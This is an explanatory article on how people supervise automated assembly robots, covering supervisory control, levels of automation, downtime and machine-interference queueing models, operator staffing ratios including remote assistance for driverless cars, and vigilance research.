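# Human supervision and monitoring of automated industrial robots in assembly

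## Assembly robots and the people who supervise them

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools through a stored sequence of positions. When a robot takes over an assembly job, people still have to program it, keep it supplied with parts, watch it run, clear its faults and decide when to switch it off. On the shop floor, this work falls mostly to an operator, who runs and watches the robot. Specialists (engineers or maintenance workers) come when the operator cannot fix a fault or is not allowed to. Research on their work belongs to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits machines and procedures to the people who use them. Most of that research dates from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

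Robots were still scarce when that research began. In *Human Factors and Robotics*, a review for the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory, Parsons and Kearsley (1981) put the world total at about 10,000. The United States had roughly 3,500 in 1980, up from 200 in 1970. Perhaps half of them were in car plants, where spot welding was the most common use. American metalworking alone then employed about 1.18 million people in assembly, so robots were doing very little of that work.

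### What a robot of 1980 could do

Robot arms were far more developed than robot sensing. Manufacturers offered arms with several geometries of movement and a wide choice of hands: grippers shaped for one component, vacuum cups for flat or delicate pieces, welding torches and spray guns. For sensing, most robots relied on interlocks, which were simple switches or light beams that permitted or blocked the next movement. An interlock could keep a press open until the robot had withdrawn its hand. A few plants had cameras, and General Motors had developed a vision system for picking specified parts off a conveyor, but no system on the market could perform complex recognition at production speed.

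Operators mostly programmed a robot by moving its arm to each position the job required, either with the buttons on a teach pendant (a hand-held control panel) or by guiding the arm through the motion by hand. The controller stored the positions and played them back on a cue. A point-to-point robot stopped accurately at each stored point but followed no controlled path in between, whereas a continuous-path robot could trace an irregular curve, usually with less accurate positioning. Engineers could also write the sequence as text in a programming language such as VAL. Goal-directed programming, in which a person states only the desired end result, was still confined to artificial intelligence laboratories.

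A robot that plays back a taught motion succeeds only if the part lies where it lay during teaching. In a chapter of the US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues noted that robots can usually weld and paint without touch or vision, because with a reliable conveyor they seldom weld or paint an object that is not there. They added that assembly had proved "a far more difficult task".

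Several things made assembly difficult for robots. Two parts that fit together have to meet within the clearance between them, and no two castings or screws are quite alike. Force sensors that could detect contact, slippage or misalignment were still under development at General Motors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and without one a robot could not directly detect that a part had caught on the rim of its hole. Parts also tended to arrive jumbled in bins, because putting them in order beforehand cost too much and because the bins served as a buffer between departments. No practical robot of the day could pick a single part out of such a heap. Some parts were also defective, and a bad screw that a worker on a manual line would throw away could halt an entire automatic machine.

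Product variety also made robots harder to use. Much of American industry made mixed products and styles in batches, and each change could require a new program and sometimes new tooling. General Dynamics engineers, whose 1980 guide to robot applications Parsons and Kearsley quoted at length, described the industrial robot as "semi-hard automation", meaning that it did repetitive work in long runs on parts that fixtures held rigidly in place. They listed complex assembly and inspection as future applications.

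### The Westinghouse pilot line

Westinghouse tried to overcome these limits with what it called an adaptable programmable assembly system, which its research center in Pittsburgh worked on from the beginning of 1977 with money from the National Science Foundation. The engineers chose two products to assemble: a small electric motor and its end bell, the cap on one end of the motor's housing. They set the motor line aside after considerable development because of software problems, and planned to test the end-bell line in the spring of 1982.

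The end-bell line had to assemble about a dozen parts, with lubrication and greasing, at six stations. Two stations used robots, and the other four used other programmable machinery. At the first station, a PUMA, a robot of roughly human size, picked up an end bell and held it before a television camera, which inspected it and identified its style. The robot dropped rejects into a bin and set good pieces on the conveyor. At the last station, the other robot presented the finished assembly for inspection and moved it into storage. A master computer and seven microcomputers controlled the line, which was supposed to handle five basic styles, 450 style configurations and numerous tolerance requirements.

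The engineers rated candidate products on scales that covered the skills operators and maintenance staff would need, fatigue, the difficulty of shutting down and restarting the equipment, and whether the union would accept the change. These ratings helped to choose a product, but they did not settle who would watch the line or what that person would see and be able to do when it stopped. No human factors engineer helped design the pilot.

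Westinghouse and the National Science Foundation did not pay for a study of the workers' side until 1980, three years into the project, and the study was small. A committee met for four days that August in Dayton, Ohio: four human factors engineers (Parsons among them), a social scientist, a union representative, one of the system's engineers, a plant manager and a personnel manager. They visited the plant in Union City, Indiana, where people still assembled small motors by hand on the line that the new system might replace. Then they proposed, merged and ranked answers to five questions, such as which people-related problems the technology would bring and what research should accompany the tests. Parsons and Kearsley conceded that the exercise yielded only opinions. Its timing is still useful evidence that one of the country's better-funded assembly projects took up the workers' role after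 its engineers had largely settled what the machines would do.

### Supervisory control

Researchers described the operator's new position using a concept from outside the factory, supervisory control, in which a computer runs a machine and a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes from time to time. The classic definition comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. A teleoperator is a machine that has sensors and often an arm and that a person operates from a distance. In Sheridan and Verplank's definition, a teleoperator under supervisory control also has a computer and can decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it remotely and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

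The idea goes back to the delay in radio signals between the Earth and the moon. The round trip takes about three seconds, so an operator on Earth who steers an arm on the moon has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. In 1967 Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and William Ferrell proposed that the operator instead send whole segments of the task, which a computer at the site would complete with its own sensors. They modeled the scheme on a human supervisor and a subordinate. The reasons for using it under the sea were different. Stirred-up mud blocks the camera's view, an operator who inspects miles of pipeline cannot stay alert for long, and a vehicle that loses its link to the surface needs a way to return by itself.

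*Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) describes a system from the MIT laboratory that divided the work of controlling a manipulator between the operator's hand movements and stored commands. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first placed the manipulator's hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then used other buttons to add the steps of gripping with a set force, turning half a revolution, pulling outward and measuring the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a threshold, the nut was still on the thread, so the program released it, went back and turned again. Otherwise the nut was free, and the program returned control to the operator. The operator could also interrupt at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

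In laboratory trials of fetching and returning tools, removing nuts, operating valves, taking samples and digging, supervisory control performed better than every form of manual control except one, in which the operator moves a replica arm and feels the forces that the remote arm meets. Removing a nut requires movements similar to those in assembly, but the trials were much less like supervising an assembly line, since each subject worked with one arm for a single task and did not have to monitor a line for a whole shift.

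Sheridan and Verplank thought supervisory control could also be useful in a factory, where the operator stands a few steps from the machine. Radio delay, one of the original reasons for it, does not apply there, but they wrote that distance was not essential. Supervisory control might still make movement faster or more accurate, let one person manage more motions at once, or relieve tedium, which was also an original reason. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a reprinted essay whose history runs to 1985, Sheridan (2020) describes how industrial robotics and remote manipulation came together. The industrial robot grew out of production machinery, as a more flexible transfer machine for runs too small to justify fixed equipment, and engineers long treated it as a separate problem from remote manipulation. The two converged because teaching a robot each new task turned out to be a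 costly bottleneck when runs were short, and because a person often had to stand by in case something went wrong.

The five parts of the supervisor's job took their standard form in National Research Council publications. Sheridan and colleagues listed them as planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, arranged them as a cycle with three speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly. Intervening leads to new instructions at longer intervals, and what a person learns feeds into new plans at longer intervals still. On a line like the one at Westinghouse, an operator might correct a feeder's speed every few minutes, reteach a gripping position after a string of dropped parts, and over some weeks learn to avoid running two awkward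 styles one after the other.

Sheridan and Hennessy also separated a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through the environment: it senses the result of its action and can respond to new information on its own. In the broad sense, the computer only has to turn a person's general command into detailed movements, even if it receives no immediate feedback. Many taught robots of 1980 had servo-control, which closes a loop around the position of the arm, but apart from a few interlocks nothing closed a loop around the part. Brooks's program could detect that a nut was still on its thread, whereas a playback robot would have made the movements for removing it and carried on. The person nearby had to supply the missing feedback. This is probably the main reason why a concept from lunar and undersea work fits early assembly robots only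 loosely, and why their operators had so much to do.

According to the 1984 report, an operator's behavior also depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual reliability. Operators who distrust a system spend extra time checking its lower-level functions, and if they distrust it enough, they prefer to do the task by hand. But the workshop also had evidence of relatively inexperienced operators who handed a task to a computer even though they could see that they did it better and faster themselves. The experts concluded that the field needed a theory of trust.

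The report also recommended that researchers move back and forth among three methods: observing real systems, where they control almost nothing; building large simulations, which are expensive and demand long training; and running small laboratory tasks, which may leave out the conditions that matter. It called experienced subjects essential. Much of the research on manufacturing relies on simulations and small tasks, so applying its findings to the assembly floor requires inference.

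### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank are best known today for a ten-step scale that divides the work of choosing an action and carrying it out between a person and a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, they devised it to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The familiar wording comes from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The right-hand column of the table applies the scale to an invented case, a screw feeder that jams in an assembly cell (a group of robots and machines that work together under one controller).

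| Level | Who decides and acts | The jammed feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts | The operator finds the jam, chooses a remedy and applies it |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives | A screen lists every remedy available |
| 3 | The computer narrows the choice to a few | The screen lists the two remedies that fit the sensor readings |
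| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | The screen recommends shaking the feed track |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses a key and the track shakes |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The track shakes after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts and always informs the person afterward | The track shakes and a message appears |
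| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The operator can find the event in a log |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | A message appears only when the program's own rule calls for one |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The track shakes; the operator has no say and gets no report |

The 1978 scale differs a little at its lowest levels, where a person does the whole job until the computer takes over to execute the decision, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). That description fits a taught robot fairly well, because a person has made every choice in the program before the arm moves.

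A real cell moves between steps on the scale. It may repeat its normal cycle for hours without human intervention, which looks like the top of the scale, and then drop to the bottom when a part jams. Sheridan and Verplank distinguish between sharing control, when a person and a computer work on the task at once, and trading control, when one is active and the other is not. Clearing a stop, an unplanned halt that a person must deal with, trades control from the machine to the operator and then back.

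Later critics found that the scale gave designers little guidance, though according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction* it was never meant for that purpose in the original paper. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the scale's single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. In assembly, the scale is most useful for stating precisely what a controller does about one particular event.

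It helps less with deciding where on the scale a task should go. Sheridan's answer, which Brooks and Sheridan quote, was that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and "hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand". On an assembly line, that leaves the supervisor to deal with bent screws, worn grippers and parts that arrive the wrong way up.

### Nine tasks for people and robots

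Parsons and Kearsley began by asking which tasks any industrial operation with robots would require. They considered the division of labor between people and robots the central issue for their profession. Designers since the psychologist Paul Fitts had usually decided it using lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Parsons and Kearsley thought such lists might prompt ideas but were too general to help anyone design a workplace.

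Parsons and Kearsley thought more highly of the detailed comparisons that Gavriel Salvendy and colleagues had published in 1980 and 1981. These industrial engineers compared human and robot abilities under headings such as manipulation, control and energy, and tested the method on the assembly of a water pump. But even a detailed comparison of abilities tends to result in each task being assigned to either a person or a robot. Parsons and Kearsley expected people and robots to share most tasks, in proportions that designers would have to investigate case by case.

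The first of their nine tasks is surveillance, or monitoring. An operator watches the end bells move from station to station and checks the status lights. Robots can partly monitor themselves and give warning signals, but the authors presumed that some human monitoring would always remain. Intervention includes setting up, starting, teaching and reprogramming robots, as well as correcting misaligned or badly fed parts, such as an end bell lying askew on the conveyor. Maintenance, whether routine or urgent, covers both software and hardware. In assembly it might mean recalibrating a gripper or finding the error in a program that fails on one style out of hundreds.

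Backup means people do the robot's job while it is out of order, for example by fitting parts by hand so the rest of the line can keep running. Parsons and Kearsley suspected that a spare robot would often work better, and they expected it would be hard to keep people proficient at work they rarely do.

Until robots could pick parts out of bins, people had to load the parts into magazines by hand. People might also carry finished assemblies to packaging, remove rejects, or sweep up cuttings. The authors noted that no one had devised a robot to do the sweeping.

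They defined supervision as managing the whole operation, including its people. It covers planning production, such as deciding which motor styles to run that day, and handling emergencies. They warned against confusing it with supervisory control, which they placed under synergy. People and robots can share inspection, with a camera passing or rejecting the clear cases and a person judging the doubtful ones. Synergy, the last of the nine, is any combination of human and robot action that works better than either alone. In their example, robots would do some of the water pump's assembly steps and people would do the rest.

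The categories overlap. An operator who sees a part jam, frees it, replaces a worn gripper finger and fits the next few parts by hand has done surveillance, intervention, maintenance and backup in perhaps ten minutes. Parsons and Kearsley also had no figures for how often each task arises or how long it takes. The scheme is useful because it includes work that a comparison of robot and worker at a single station leaves out.

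Joseph Engelberger, the president of the robot maker Unimation, had similarly observed in 1974 that where a robot seems to have taken over completely, some human work has usually appeared elsewhere in the operation. His example was a die-casting plant in which one worker scheduled, programmed, serviced and monitored five robots. Engelberger had a commercial interest in promoting robots, and unloading castings is far more uniform than assembly, so this ratio is weak evidence of how many assembly robots one person could manage.

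### The missing studies

All of this was analysis, and Parsons and Kearsley wrote in October 1981 that "to date, essentially no empirical studies have addressed human factors engineering in robotics." The abstract of the journal version, *Robotics and human factors*, instead refers to "a few human factors studies", though it also calls for more. Studies were scarce because few human factors researchers had worked in manufacturing or artificial intelligence, and until shortly before then there had been only a handful of robot installations to study. The closest evidence came from teleoperators, which differ from assembly robots in that a person controls them throughout.

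Parsons and Kearsley suggested an experiment similar to the principal Hawthorne study, the best-known investigation of factory work, in which researchers recorded the output of women assembling telephone relays. The new experiment would study a mixed group of people and robots, and would measure communication and job satisfaction as well as production.

Four universities produced much of the research that followed, which took other forms. At Purdue, Salvendy's group moved from comparing abilities to experiments on the supervision of flexible manufacturing systems, in which automatic transport links several computer-controlled machines that can make different parts in mixed order. William Rouse, one of the nine experts at the 1983 workshop, had his laboratory at Georgia Tech, where researchers studied fault diagnosis and the control of simulated manufacturing systems. At Carnegie Mellon, a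 student-staffed project had estimated in 1981 how many factory tasks robots could take over, and other researchers there later interviewed workers in a plant before and after its first robot arrived. Psychologists at Sheffield also worked in factories, comparing the downtime of computer-controlled machines (time idle when they should have been producing) before and after operators gained the authority to correct faults themselves.

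## Why assembly robots stop and how many one person can tend

Bad parts cause most stops in automatic assembly. A screw without a slot jams in its feed track, or a casting with a burr will not enter its hole, and assembly stops until someone removes the part. Jones, Pettitt and Kaloo, in *Automatic Assembly Design Project 1968/9*, described manual assemblers as "inspection devices" because they deal with bad parts as they work. The team was planning a machine at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, to assemble 1.25 million contact blocks a year for an electrical switch. Companies that already ran assembly machines regarded bad parts as the main cause of stops.

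Buying better parts to prevent stops was expensive. According to typical prices that one large user of assembly machines gave the Cranfield team, suppliers charged the standard price for parts with 1% defects, 50% more for 0.5% and 150% more for 0.1%. Materials made up more than nine-tenths of the cost of a contact block, so the team accepted 1%. They also considered devices that would inspect each part before it entered the machine, but these added cost and complexity and could slow the feeding. Engineers could also rarely define in advance everything that makes a part "good". Many users bought parts of reasonable quality and had people clear the jams.

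### The downtime formula

The production engineer Geoffrey Boothroyd developed the standard way to calculate the lost production. It applies to an indexing machine, which moves all its half-finished assemblies forward together, one station at a time, so a stop at any station stops all the others. The method assumes that each of n stations adds one part, that a share x of the parts is defective, and that a share m of those defective parts jam. An undisturbed cycle takes t seconds, and a person needs T seconds to clear a jam.

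Each cycle uses n parts, of which nx are defective on average and nmx jam. The jams therefore add nmxT seconds to the average cycle, and the downtime share D is that addition divided by the whole:

D = nmxT / (t + nmxT)

Suppose a line has ten stations, each of which uses one part per 6-second cycle. Suppose also that 1% of parts are defective, half of the defective parts jam, and each jam takes 30 seconds to clear. A hundred cycles use 1,000 parts, of which ten are defective and five jam. The cycles take 600 seconds and clearing the jams takes 150, so the line is down 20% of the time. In an hour it completes 480 cycles and stops 24 times, or once every two and a half minutes.

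When a defective part does not jam, the machine builds it into a product, so about 24 of the 480 products the line makes each hour are faulty and only about 456 are good. If the line never received a defective part, it would make 600 an hour.

Faster machines lose a larger share of their time to stops, because a person takes just as long to pull out a screw. If engineers cut the cycle from 6 seconds to 3, downtime rises from 20% to 33% and the operator faces 40 stops an hour instead of 24. Output rises by two-thirds instead of doubling.

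In an example from Assembly Magazine, a trade publication, a system builds 50 five-part products a minute, and five parts in 10,000 jam, a tenth of the rate in the example above. The system stops after every 8 minutes of running and takes 2 minutes to restart, so it is down 20% of the time. The ten-station line has the same downtime, but its operator deals with 24 short stops an hour instead of six long ones. The downtime figure alone does not show how different the two jobs are.

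Boothroyd's formula describes dedicated machinery, and robots change some of its terms. A single robot that fits all ten parts might take 30 seconds per assembly. With the same parts and clearing time, it would be down less than 5% of the time and stop about six times an hour, mainly because it works slowly. Teaching notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) compare a line with several robots to a special-purpose line whose stations do not move in step, with robots in place of the single-purpose workheads. Defective parts can halt those stations too. A robot with force sensing might withdraw a badly seated part and try again, which would reduce m, but few robots of the early 1980s could do that.

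### Buffers and attendants

Stations that do not move in step can have a buffer between them, a short queue of half-finished assemblies. When one station jams, the next one works through the buffer, so the line keeps producing if someone clears the jam before the buffer runs out. Without buffers, a line can be much less efficient than its individual stations. Assembly Magazine quotes an estimate of 60% to 70% overall efficiency for 30 linked stations that are each 99% efficient.

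The Cranfield team used a simulation from the University of Salford to choose the size of their buffers. Their machine would feed parts at eight stations on a 4-second cycle, with 1% bad parts and an average of 30 seconds to clear a jam. If every bad part jams, downtime without buffers is 37.5% by Boothroyd's formula. In the simulation, buffers cut this to 23%, with little further gain beyond seven assemblies per buffer. Seven assemblies at 4 seconds each keep the next station running for 28 seconds, which is nearly as long as an attendant needs to clear an average jam but far too short to cover a breakdown that takes an hour to repair.

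Jones and colleagues also estimated how many attendants the machine would need. About 15 kinds of component would have to be refilled six times per shift, at 13 minutes per kind each time. Loading would therefore take 19.5 hours of work per eight-hour shift, while dealing with faults would take only 2.5 hours. The team concluded that one machine needed three attendants. They planned to hire people with "a suitable degree of intelligence" but no great skill, and to leave major breakdowns to specialists.

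The team then asked whether it would pay to employ standby operators, who would do a failed station's work by hand at half the machine's speed. If each of the 11 stations had a 98% chance of getting through a shift, two standby operators gave the largest saving, about £34,000 a year. The second operator added only about £1,400 of that, and a third would have cost more than the line gained. These were a design committee's estimates, based partly on hypothetical figures. The committee advised against automating the product because a manual line with mechanical aids and 15 people would have been more profitable once maintenance and lost efficiency were counted. The study's staffing plan is still unusually complete, with a ratio of three people to one machine.

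### One operator and several machines

Boothroyd's formula assumes that someone starts clearing a jam as soon as it occurs. But an operator tending several machines may be busy with one when another stops, so the second stays idle for longer than its own fault requires. Industrial engineers call this machine interference. Statisticians were publishing solutions by 1950, and the same mathematics applies to textile winding and to computer terminals that share a processor. In *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, Sztrik (2001) lists several names for this family of models, including machine repair and the finite-population model.

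The simplest model has one operator and N identical machines. Each machine runs for a while, then stops and waits for the operator to clear it. Running times and clearing times are random, with exponential distributions, so a machine that has run for an hour is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just restarted. Besides N, the only quantity that matters is r, the mean clearing time divided by the mean running time.

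Suppose that k machines are down. The other N − k can still stop, so the rate of new stops is proportional to N − k, while the operator clears one machine at a time at a constant rate. Over a long period, the line must pass from k stopped machines to k + 1 as often as it passes back. The probability of having k + 1 machines down is therefore (N − k)r times the probability of having k down. Starting from P₀, the probability that nothing is down, and multiplying step by step gives

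Pₖ = [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ P₀

These probabilities have to add up to one, so

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ, with k running from 0 to N.

The operator is busy whenever at least one machine is down, which is a fraction 1 − P₀ of the time. Over the long run, machines stop as often as the operator restarts them, so the average number running is (1 − P₀)/r.

The table shows the results for r = 0.1, with machines that run for five minutes on average and take 30 seconds to clear.

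| Machines per operator | Share of time each machine runs | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before clearing begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 35% | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 86% | 52% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 83% | 66% | 33 seconds |
| 12 | 73% | 88% | 79 seconds |
| 16 | 61% | 98% | 2 minutes 41 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | almost 100% | 4 minutes 31 seconds |

A machine with its own operator would run 91% of the time. With six machines per operator, the loss in running time is still modest, and the operator has nothing to clear for nearly half the shift. With twelve, each machine runs only 73% of the time. Beyond about 16, extra machines add almost no running time, because one operator can keep at most 1/r machines running on average, or ten here.

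Whether one operator should tend six or twelve machines depends on what an idle machine costs compared with the operator's wages. A plant with cheap machines and expensive labor may reasonably accept 73%. *The queuing theory machine interference model* (1995) gave process designers and production managers a ready-made procedure for such decisions.

For assembly, r = 0.1 is probably optimistic. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a five-stage automatic assembly machine ran for an average of five minutes without a fault and operated 80% to 90% of the time, which gives an r between 0.11 and 0.25. The ten-station line in Boothroyd's example has an r of 0.25, because it runs for two minutes and then takes half a minute to clear. An operator with four such lines would keep each running 69% of the time and clear about 83 jams an hour. Joseph Engelberger's die-casting worker, who looked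 after five robots and also scheduled and programmed them, could hardly have done so if each had stopped every two minutes.

The model also leaves out much of what an operator does. It omits the time needed to notice that a machine has stopped, walk to it and work out what is wrong, and diagnosis can take longer than the repair. It also omits faults that do not stop the machine and that nobody sees. If walking and diagnosis add 30 seconds to a 30-second clearance, r doubles to 0.2 and six machines run 67% of the time instead of 86%. The operator in the model works as fast in the eighth hour as in the first and is allowed to clear every fault without calling a specialist.

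The assumption that stops are random and independent is doubtful too, because bad parts often come from the same delivery. A box of badly cut screws can stop one machine ten times in a quarter of an hour, and if several machines use screws from that delivery, they will all need the operator at once. The line then does worse than the model predicts.

### Hwang's experiment

The queueing model treats the operator as a server with a fixed speed. But according to the inverted-U theory in psychology, people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when they are bored or overloaded. An operator might therefore respond slowly with four machines, because hardly anything happens, or with 20, because too much does, and fastest with some number in between.

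For a doctoral dissertation at Purdue, *Human Supervisory Performance in Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, Hwang tested this idea with 30 subjects who supervised a simulated system of 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 machines. The experiment also compared two ways of dividing tasks between the person and the computer (high and low allocation) and two orders of presenting the tasks. Hwang recorded heart activity and breathing rate as signs of arousal, and gave the subjects two questionnaires on stress. Hwang hypothesized that there was an optimal number of machines and that it would depend on the allocation of tasks.

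Response times did not follow an inverted U. The number of machines affected neither performance nor stress, but the allocation of tasks significantly affected performance and the stress that subjects reported. Hwang concluded that the supervisor's tasks are critical but the size of the system is not, for systems of 4 to 20 machines and "with the allocations studied".

The queueing model predicts Hwang's result for a system whose machines seldom need a person. In the table above, where r is 0.1, going from 4 to 20 machines makes a stopped machine wait nearly 30 times as long. But the number of machines matters in the model only through the total work they generate, roughly N times r. If r is 0.01, an operator with four machines keeps each running 99.0% of the time and an operator with 20 keeps each running 98.8% of the time, a difference too small for any experiment of ordinary size to detect.

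The effect of task allocation also fits the model. Handing tasks to the computer reduces the time the operator spends on each machine, and so reduces r. In the table, twelve machines run 73% of the time, or 91% if the computer does half of the operator's work on each machine. The choice of tasks also affects how hard the work is, which may explain why subjects found one allocation more stressful. A queueing model cannot represent this difficulty.

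The discrepancy may also arise because the two calculations measure different things. The queueing result includes the time a stopped machine spends waiting for attention. An experiment that times a person's response from the moment they turn to a problem leaves out that wait. In such an experiment, people might respond as quickly with 20 machines as with four, even though the plant would lose far more production.

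The failure to find a difference also does not establish that there is none. The size of the effect that a study of 30 people could detect depends on how many of the five machine levels each person worked at. If each person worked at only one, there would be six people per level, and a comparison of two levels would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of behavior. If everyone worked at all five levels, a difference of about half a standard deviation would be detectable. The comparison of the two allocations was more sensitive because it divided the same sample in two rather than in five.

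The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people become overwhelmed simply because a screen shows more machines, but it does not show that one operator can tend 20 assembly robots. A flexible manufacturing system usually cuts metal, and a machine tool may work on one piece for a long time, while an assembly line with 1% bad parts can stop every few minutes. Hwang's subjects also did not have to walk to a machine and pull out a bent screw.

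### Interventions in car plants

Robot makers now publish some figures on how often people step in, but seldom the ones the model requires. The best-documented recent case is a trial of Figure 02, a humanoid robot, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two of the robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture during the 11-month project, and conventional six-axis robots then welded them. This is loading rather than assembly, but placing each part within a 5-millimeter tolerance raises some of the same difficulties.

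Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives three performance targets: a complete cycle time of 84 seconds, all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and zero interventions per shift. The company defined an intervention as any time a human must pause or reset the robot. It reported more than 1,250 hours of running and more than 90,000 parts loaded, but did not publish the number of interventions.

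At three parts to a load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or 24 an hour. The robot could fail two of the 240 loads in a ten-hour shift and still meet its accuracy target, but it would miss its intervention target if a person had to straighten the part each time. The ten-station line in Boothroyd's example would stop 240 times in ten hours. A humanoid that needed help even five times a shift would be a great improvement on that, although it also handles far fewer parts. Calculating how many such robots one operator could tend requires the actual number of interventions and the time each one took.

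### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless car companies face the same staffing question on a larger scale, and they have published more about their remote staff than about their cars' stops. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on February 17, 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Each week the fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. If staffing is constant around the clock, that is about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty.

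Regulators in China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026). The article cites Waymo's ratio as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations on its own. Arithmetic supports a limited version of that claim. Even if all 70 agents worked without a pause and every vehicle were on the road, each vehicle could receive no more than 84 seconds of attention an hour on average. By comparison, the ten-station assembly line takes 12 minutes of an operator's time an hour.

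The ratio does not show how often the cars request help, since 84 seconds could be one long consultation or a dozen short ones. Waymo's agents also work as a pool, rather than each watching particular cars as an operator with six machines would. A vehicle that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a free agent with the right certification, who returns to the pool after an exchange that typically lasts seconds. If ten operators shared 60 of the machines in the table instead of taking six each, the machines would run almost 91% of the time rather than 86%, because a stopped machine would hardly ever wait while another operator stood idle. On a factory floor, the time spent walking between machines would offset part of that gain.

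Waiting also has different consequences for driverless vehicles. A jammed assembly line produces nothing until someone arrives, whereas Waymo told the US Senate that its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no specialist responds to an Aurora driverless truck, it should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. By these accounts, a shortage of staff causes delays but does not make the vehicles less safe. However, the model's assumption that each response solves the problem can fail for these vehicles too. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

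In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their vehicles, and all seven declined to say. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It gave no total, so the share could have fallen even if the number of requests did not. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate.

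Published counts can also mislead when companies and workers count different events. In his original letter, Senator Edward J. Markey cited a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. For all of 2020, Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. Nobody has explained the gap, but a manufacturer would produce a similar one if it logged only the stops that needed a specialist and not the jams that an operator cleared in ten seconds.

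The companies disclosed more about working hours, which affect fatigue, a factor not included in the queueing model. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Such different rules for similar work suggest that the industry has no agreed estimate of how long a person can do it well.

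Zoox came closest to describing how a company could set the ratio from day to day. In its letter to Markey, it wrote that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time. When one center is overloaded, Zoox can bring in more people, transfer requests to another center, or offer fewer cars to the public.

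## Watching for faults that seldom come

The staffing calculations assume that someone notices at once when a machine needs help. A jam is easy to notice because the line stops. But the ten-station line in Boothroyd's example also builds about 24 faulty products an hour from defective parts that do not jam, and a person has to spot these while everything seems to be running well. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War.

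### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test, a simple imitation of radar watching. A pointer moved around a blank white face in small steps, one a second. About one step in a hundred was twice as long as the rest, and the subject had to report each double step. A full session lasted two hours.

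*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews in a 1993 US National Research Council book, reports that accuracy dropped about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. Across many later tasks, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and later writers on automation based their half-hour limit on watching on this finding.

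*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other. Even fresh subjects missed between 15% and 33% of the signals, so a plant could not rely on a rested person to catch every silent fault, even in the first few minutes.

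Mackworth also found that giving subjects a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session or feedback on their results could reduce or remove the decline in detection over time. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Seeing a fault and reporting it

A person who misses a fault may have been unable to tell it from normal running, or may have suspected it and kept quiet. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets introduced in 1954, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that every event, faulty or normal, leaves an impression on the watcher, and that faults leave stronger impressions on average, though the two ranges overlap. The watcher reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

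The calculation needs only the hit rate (the share of real faults that the watcher reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal events that the watcher wrongly reports as faults). If both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

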